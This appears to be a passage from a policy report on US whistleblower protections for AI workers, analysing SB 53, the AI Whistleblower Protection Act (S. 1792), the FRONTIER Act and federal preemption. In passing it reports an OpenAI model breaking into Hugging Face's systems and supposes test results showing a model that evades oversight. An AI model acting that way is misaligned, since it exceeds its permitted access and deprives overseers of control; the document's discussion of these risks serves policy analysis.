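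The campaign asked companies to publish, at a minimum, their full policies, including whom they protect, what those people can report and how the company investigates. Ideally, companies would also publish figures on reports, outcomes and retaliation complaints, and on how well employees know and trust the system. Those figures would help fill the gap in evidence about AI workers, although employees might not answer their own company's survey candidly. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that one AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but he declined to name the company.

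Published policies can still have weaknesses. Transformer described OpenAI's as quite general, with little detail about specific protections. It also noted that reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if an employee sued. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels*, a review of what seven frontier developers had disclosed, found wide differences in the channels' scope, their protections against retaliation and the independence of the people who review reports.

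Employees also need to know how a company's policy applies to reports to the government. OpenAI has said that it never tried to stop staff from making disclosures to regulators. But employees who are allowed to contact regulators may still not know which one to contact, or whether the law protects a warning that involves no violation. A useful policy would list the officials a tester can warn under each law and note where the law is unclear, as SB 53 is about senators. A company has little incentive to explain this, because it would usually prefer to hear about the problem first.

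### Why a company's promise is weaker than a statute

Suppose an AI company's policy promises never to retaliate against anyone who raises a safety concern in good faith. That promise is broader than SB 53's protection, so if the company keeps its promise, a product engineer who happens to see alarming test results is better protected by the policy than by the act.

If a company breaks its own policy by firing an employee, the policy often gives her only the right to complain to the people who fired her, whereas a statute lets her take the company to a court or an agency. Courts in many states will sometimes enforce a promise in an employee handbook as a contract, but employers commonly prevent this by adding a statement that the handbook is not a contract.

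The company can also change its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the voluntary safety commitments of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Some companies had weakened commitments over time without clear justification, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about important actions. The study covered safety frameworks, not whistleblowing policies, but a company can revise either. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but it doesn't make a separate promise not to retaliate binding in the same way.

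AIWI argues that a policy gives real protection only if it creates rights that an individual employee can enforce in court. A company could do this by writing the policy into employment contracts, naming the government recipients it covers, and agreeing not to send disputes about it to private arbitration.

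## Bills in Congress that would cover AI workers

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would forbid employers in every state to retaliate against people who report certain AI dangers to Congress, a regulator or a manager, even if no one has broken a law. Some AI companies already promise workers this protection, but the bill would make it a legal right. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before January 3, 2027.

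### What workers could report

The bill is S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be any of the following:

- a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, which the bill calls an "AI security vulnerability";
- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
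- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill uses the term "AI violation" for both violations of law and failures to respond to a danger.

The wording on security is the easiest to satisfy. An engineer who discovers that outsiders could copy a model's weights wouldn't have to name a law, prove that the theft would hurt anyone, or show that her managers had ignored her. But this wording covers only failures that could let a "person" acquire the technology. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, the danger came from the model's actions rather than the risk of someone stealing it. An employee who had foreseen the break-in would probably have had to rely on the wording about danger.

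The bill would protect an employee who reports to any member or committee of Congress, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, or someone else at the company with authority to deal with the problem. She wouldn't have to tell the company first. The bill would also protect testimony in a congressional investigation. It doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators, so it would not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR.

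The bill requires a whistleblower to have a reasonable belief, so a sincere warning without good grounds would not qualify for protection. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* makes the bill sound more generous than it is when it says that whistleblowers need only act in good faith.

### Whom it would protect

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. It sets no minimum for computing power or revenue, so it would bind a ten-person start-up as well as OpenAI. The employer doesn't have to be an AI company. The bill covers dangers from the use of AI, so a nurse could use it if her hospital ignored dangerous mistakes by an AI diagnostic system.

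| Worker who writes to a senator about a danger | Would the bill protect her? |
|---|---|
| Safety researcher employed by the developer | Probably, if she has good reason to think the company is handling a specific danger badly |
| Self-employed tester whom the developer pays | Yes, on the same terms |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | Only from retaliation by the evaluator |
| Former employee of the developer | Yes, from retaliation that affects her post-employment terms |

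The safety researcher would have a good claim if her managers had read her results and approved the release without changes. If they had delayed the release and ordered more tests, the company could argue it had responded appropriately. Either way, she would have to explain how a model that evades oversight could hurt people, because the bill requires a specific danger.

The outside evaluator's employee is in a weaker position because the developer doesn't pay her. The bill would bar her own employer from firing her, but the developer could still end the evaluation or cut off her access to its models. It also wouldn't protect her for raising the problem with the developer's managers, because the only managers it covers reports to are those at her own employer.

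In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also forbid retaliation by any organization that can influence that person's work under a written contract, even if it does not pay them.

The bill would have solved only part of the problem Daniel Kokotajlo faced when he left OpenAI. If OpenAI had canceled his vested equity because he wrote to a senator about a danger, he could have brought a claim. But he risked losing the equity earlier, when he refused to sign an exit agreement. Refusing to sign isn't a disclosure, so the bill would not clearly have protected him.

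### Words a court would have to settle

Gitau and colleagues' main criticism of the text is of the phrase "failure to appropriately respond." They say no other federal whistleblower law contains such a condition, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They want Congress to delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself.

They overstate the burden on a worker when they say she would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. She would need only a reasonable belief in each. But they are right that the phrase would cause problems. A tester may know a dangerous model well but not know what executives have decided to do about it. She might have to ask before she went to Congress, and asking would alert the company.

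The bill also protects only a "lawful act." A company might argue that an employee acted unlawfully by breaking her confidentiality agreement, but the bill doesn't allow any contract to waive the rights it creates. It has no similar provision for someone who copies thousands of files or reveals classified information.

The bill is less clear about whether a report to a state official would count. It refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without requiring that the agency be federal, so an employee could argue that the phrase includes California's Attorney General. But Gitau and colleagues recommend adding state regulators and attorneys general to the list, which suggests they don't think the current wording is enough.

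### A short deadline behind a long one

As under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker would first complain to the Labor Department and could take her case to a federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days.

Under the bill, a worker must complain to the department before going to court. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, but it borrows the procedures of the whistleblower law for aviation workers, which allows 90 days. Legal 500 describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim, but that period applies only to the court action.

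Suppose the bill were already law and a company fired the safety researcher on January 8, 2027. She would probably have to file a complaint by April 8, 90 days later. If she waited a year because she had read that she had six years, she could lose her claim. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same aviation procedures but sets its own deadline of 180 days, which avoids this problem. The sponsors of S. 1792 could also set a deadline by adding one sentence to the bill.

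The bill has a similar gap on causation. It applies the contributing-factor test to complaints at the Labor Department but doesn't specify which test a court should use. A company could argue that the words "because of" impose the harder but-for test in court. The employee would reply that Congress can't have meant to make her case harder to prove just because the department was slow. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids this dispute too, by applying the easier test in court.

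The remedies are stronger. A worker who wins would get her job back, double back pay with interest, compensation for other harm, and her legal costs. The bill expressly bars contract terms that require a worker to go through arbitration before she seeks relief, so it should avoid the dispute that has arisen under the contractor statutes. It offers no reward for information.

### How it compares with recommended practice

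In their July 2026 guide to AI whistleblowing law, Ganz and Koch describe what they think a strong statute should contain. S. 1792 follows some of their recommendations.

| Recommendation | S. 1792 |
|---|---|
| Protect reports of dangers that break no law | Partly, because the company must also have failed to respond appropriately |
| Protect reports of both federal and state violations | Federal only |
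| Accept a reasonable belief | Yes |
| Protect reports made as part of the worker's job | Not mentioned |
| Protect refusal to break the law | No |
| Cover outside evaluators | Not against the developer |
| Protect reports to managers, regulators and Congress | Yes |
| Use the contributing-factor test | Yes at the Labor Department, unclear in court |
| Allow at least three years to bring a claim | Apparently not for the first complaint |
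| Override confidentiality agreements and forced arbitration | Yes |
| Count equity as part of lost pay | Not mentioned |
| Protect workers on visas | No |
| Require notice of rights and an anonymous internal channel | No |
| Fine companies and prosecute managers who retaliate | No |

Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, say the bill already meets most of the requirements for strong AI whistleblower legislation. That seems generous given the number of recommendations it meets, but the bill does fairly well on those that determine whether an AI employee has any federal claim.

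The limit to federal violations matters more for AI than for most industries because states have written more of the rules. For example, a developer that ignored the safety framework SB 53 requires it to publish would violate California law. The bill would protect an employee who told a senator about this only if the same conduct also broke a federal law or was a failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger.

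The bill would also leave many employees with confidentiality agreements unsure of their position. A company could not enforce an agreement against a protected disclosure, but the bill would not punish it for asking staff to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this helps only people who have already decided to speak. They want Congress to copy SEC Rule 21F-17 and make the agreement itself a violation.

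Gitau and colleagues propose adding heavy penalties. The Labor Department could fine an organization up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, so retaliating against one engineer could cost a company with $20 billion in revenue as much as $200 million. A manager who knowingly retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. These penalties would deter companies far more than back pay does, but they would also give the industry a much stronger reason to oppose the bill.

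Ganz and Koch's guide doesn't recommend protecting public disclosures, because US law has no precedent for it. But the analysis they wrote with Gitau and Sayidali in the same month recommends protecting them when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. A bill that followed the guide would be easier to pass, but one that followed the analysis would let an employee whom regulators had ignored warn the public without losing her legal protection.

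### Objections to the bill

Most published criticism of S. 1792 comes from supporters who want it to be stronger. Arguments against it are easier to find in disputes about other laws and individual employees.

One worry is that employees would leak secrets. OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers in October by saying they had mishandled sensitive information. A model's weights or training methods could be valuable to a foreign government, and the bill sets no rules for how a senator's office should store them. Supporters can reply that the bill protects only reports to officials and managers, so it would not protect an employee who gave a secret to a competitor. Employees could also usually describe a danger without handing over the technology. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, argues that restrictive agreements already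 discourage employees from telling the government, including Congress, what they know.

Another concern is meritless claims. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to SB 53's danger standard as subjective, and S. 1792 is more exposed to this criticism because, unlike SB 53, it doesn't require a threat to more than 50 people. Sayidali and colleagues answer that federal law has protected reports of substantial and specific dangers for decades. The aviation procedures also let the Labor Department dismiss weak complaints and charge a worker up to $1,000 toward the employer's legal fees for a frivolous one. That sum would hardly deter a well-paid AI engineer, so the reasonable-belief requirement would have to screen out most meritless claims.

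The harder problem is that Labor Department investigators might have to decide whether a company responded appropriately to a technical danger that experts disagree about. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies receiving AI reports have access to technical experts, but S. 1792 doesn't give the department any experts or money to hire them.

The California business groups also argued that existing law already protected AI workers. That argument partly applies to S. 1792, because employees of listed companies are already protected when they report fraud, and New York's section 740 already covers dangers to the public. But an engineer at a private company in California who isn't a covered employee under SB 53 has no clear protection if she warns a senator about a danger the company has honestly disclosed, and S. 1792 could protect her. Even in New York, the bill would let workers go to Congress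 without telling a supervisor first and would keep their claims out of forced arbitration.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also co-sponsors H.R. 3460, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a much broader proposal that would require the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits. It would also forbid AI companies to retaliate against employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Workers who won a retaliation case would get much the same remedies as under S. 1792, including double back pay.

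That summary mentions only violations of law, so the draft doesn't appear to protect employees who report dangers that involve no violation. If a developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework, an employee could report a violation of the new federal rules. But if the developer followed its framework, published the safety researcher's alarming results and released the model anyway, she would have no violation to report.

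The draft also omits two of California's existing requirements. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California's SB 53 and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, require developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

Those who wrote the draft later split it into 11 bills to suit the committees that would consider them, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. The title of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) sums up the group's view of the bill.

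It is unclear whether the ban on retaliation survived the split. Saxena lists the main duties the FRONTIER Act would give developers as publishing information, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and accepting outside review, but doesn't list a ban on retaliation. The ban might have gone into a separate bill for the committee that handles labor law. The act would also create a confidential way to report critical safety incidents, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), but confidentiality alone would not protect an employee whose company worked out who made the report.

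### What would happen to state protections

The Great American AI Act would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This provision would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would leave in place state laws that apply generally and claims that courts created.

SB 53's employee protections would probably not survive the draft. An employee could argue that they regulate how a company treats its staff, not how it develops models. But they apply only to frontier developers, so they are hard to describe as general employment law. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of the draft's sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and includes whistleblower protection among the standards that belong at the federal level. The Future of Privacy Forum also expects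 the draft to affect these three laws most.

The same document says that general labor and workplace protections would remain. An employee could therefore still use each of the following:

- California's section 1102.5, to report violations of law, including the new federal AI rules;
- New York's section 740 or the Illinois Whistleblower Act, to report violations or dangers;
- the public-policy exception, in states that recognize it.

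California's safety testers would lose the most, because the draft would remove their right under SB 53 to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and would not replace it. Testers in New York would keep their right to report dangers because it comes from a general employment law. If Congress enacted the preemption but dropped the ban on retaliation, Californians would not get even the draft's narrower federal protection.

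S. 1792 has no preemption clause, so it would add to state protections. A coalition of whistleblower groups supported the bill and opposed federal preemption in a December 2025 letter. If Congress passed both S. 1792 and preemption, the bill would protect most workers from retaliation more broadly than SB 53 does, because it covers more people and smaller dangers. It would not replace SB 53's notices or anonymous reporting channel.

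### Progress in this Congress

Grassley's original co-sponsors on S. 1792 were the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project endorsed the bill. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, 22 groups wrote in its favor to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health and labor committee. But LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) shows that the committee had taken no recorded action on the bill by June 2026, more than a year after receiving it.

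That month, Grassley and Coons tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The amendment does not appear to have become law.

In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, Legal 500 reports. A single senator can block such a request, as CBS News explains in *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The attempt evidently failed, because the bill was still pending in November. Legal 500 doesn't name an objector or give a reason, and neither seems to be public. A Republican objection blocked a different AI safety bill, from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, at about the same time, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore,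 2026), but that doesn't show who blocked Grassley's.

The House proposals have also moved slowly. At a broadband industry conference in September, Obernolte said he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and said Congress could combine the separate bills for a December vote, Saxena reports. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes criticism of the draft's preemption clause in June by civil society, AI safety and labor groups. Some companies also opposed the draft, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

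### The next Congress

All bills still pending on January 3 will expire. Grassley or another member can reintroduce S. 1792 with the same text, but it will get a new number and start again in committee.

Democrats will then control both chambers, so the health and labor committee will have a new chair, who could schedule the vote that Cassidy never held. House Democrats have already asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. A whistleblower bill is also cheaper and simpler than a system of licensed auditors, and it doesn't require Democrats to agree on preemption.

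Most bills need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster. Democrats won at least 56 seats, so they may still need up to four Republican votes. Grassley and Hawley would be obvious candidates. President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber.

The FRONTIER Act's future is harder to predict. Obernolte will be in the minority, but Trahan will be in the majority, and some Democrats want to move quickly. Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said Congress needed "to get Jay's legislation done," according to Saxena. Other Democrats may refuse to give up state laws for a federal system that a Republican administration would run. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a much broader ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
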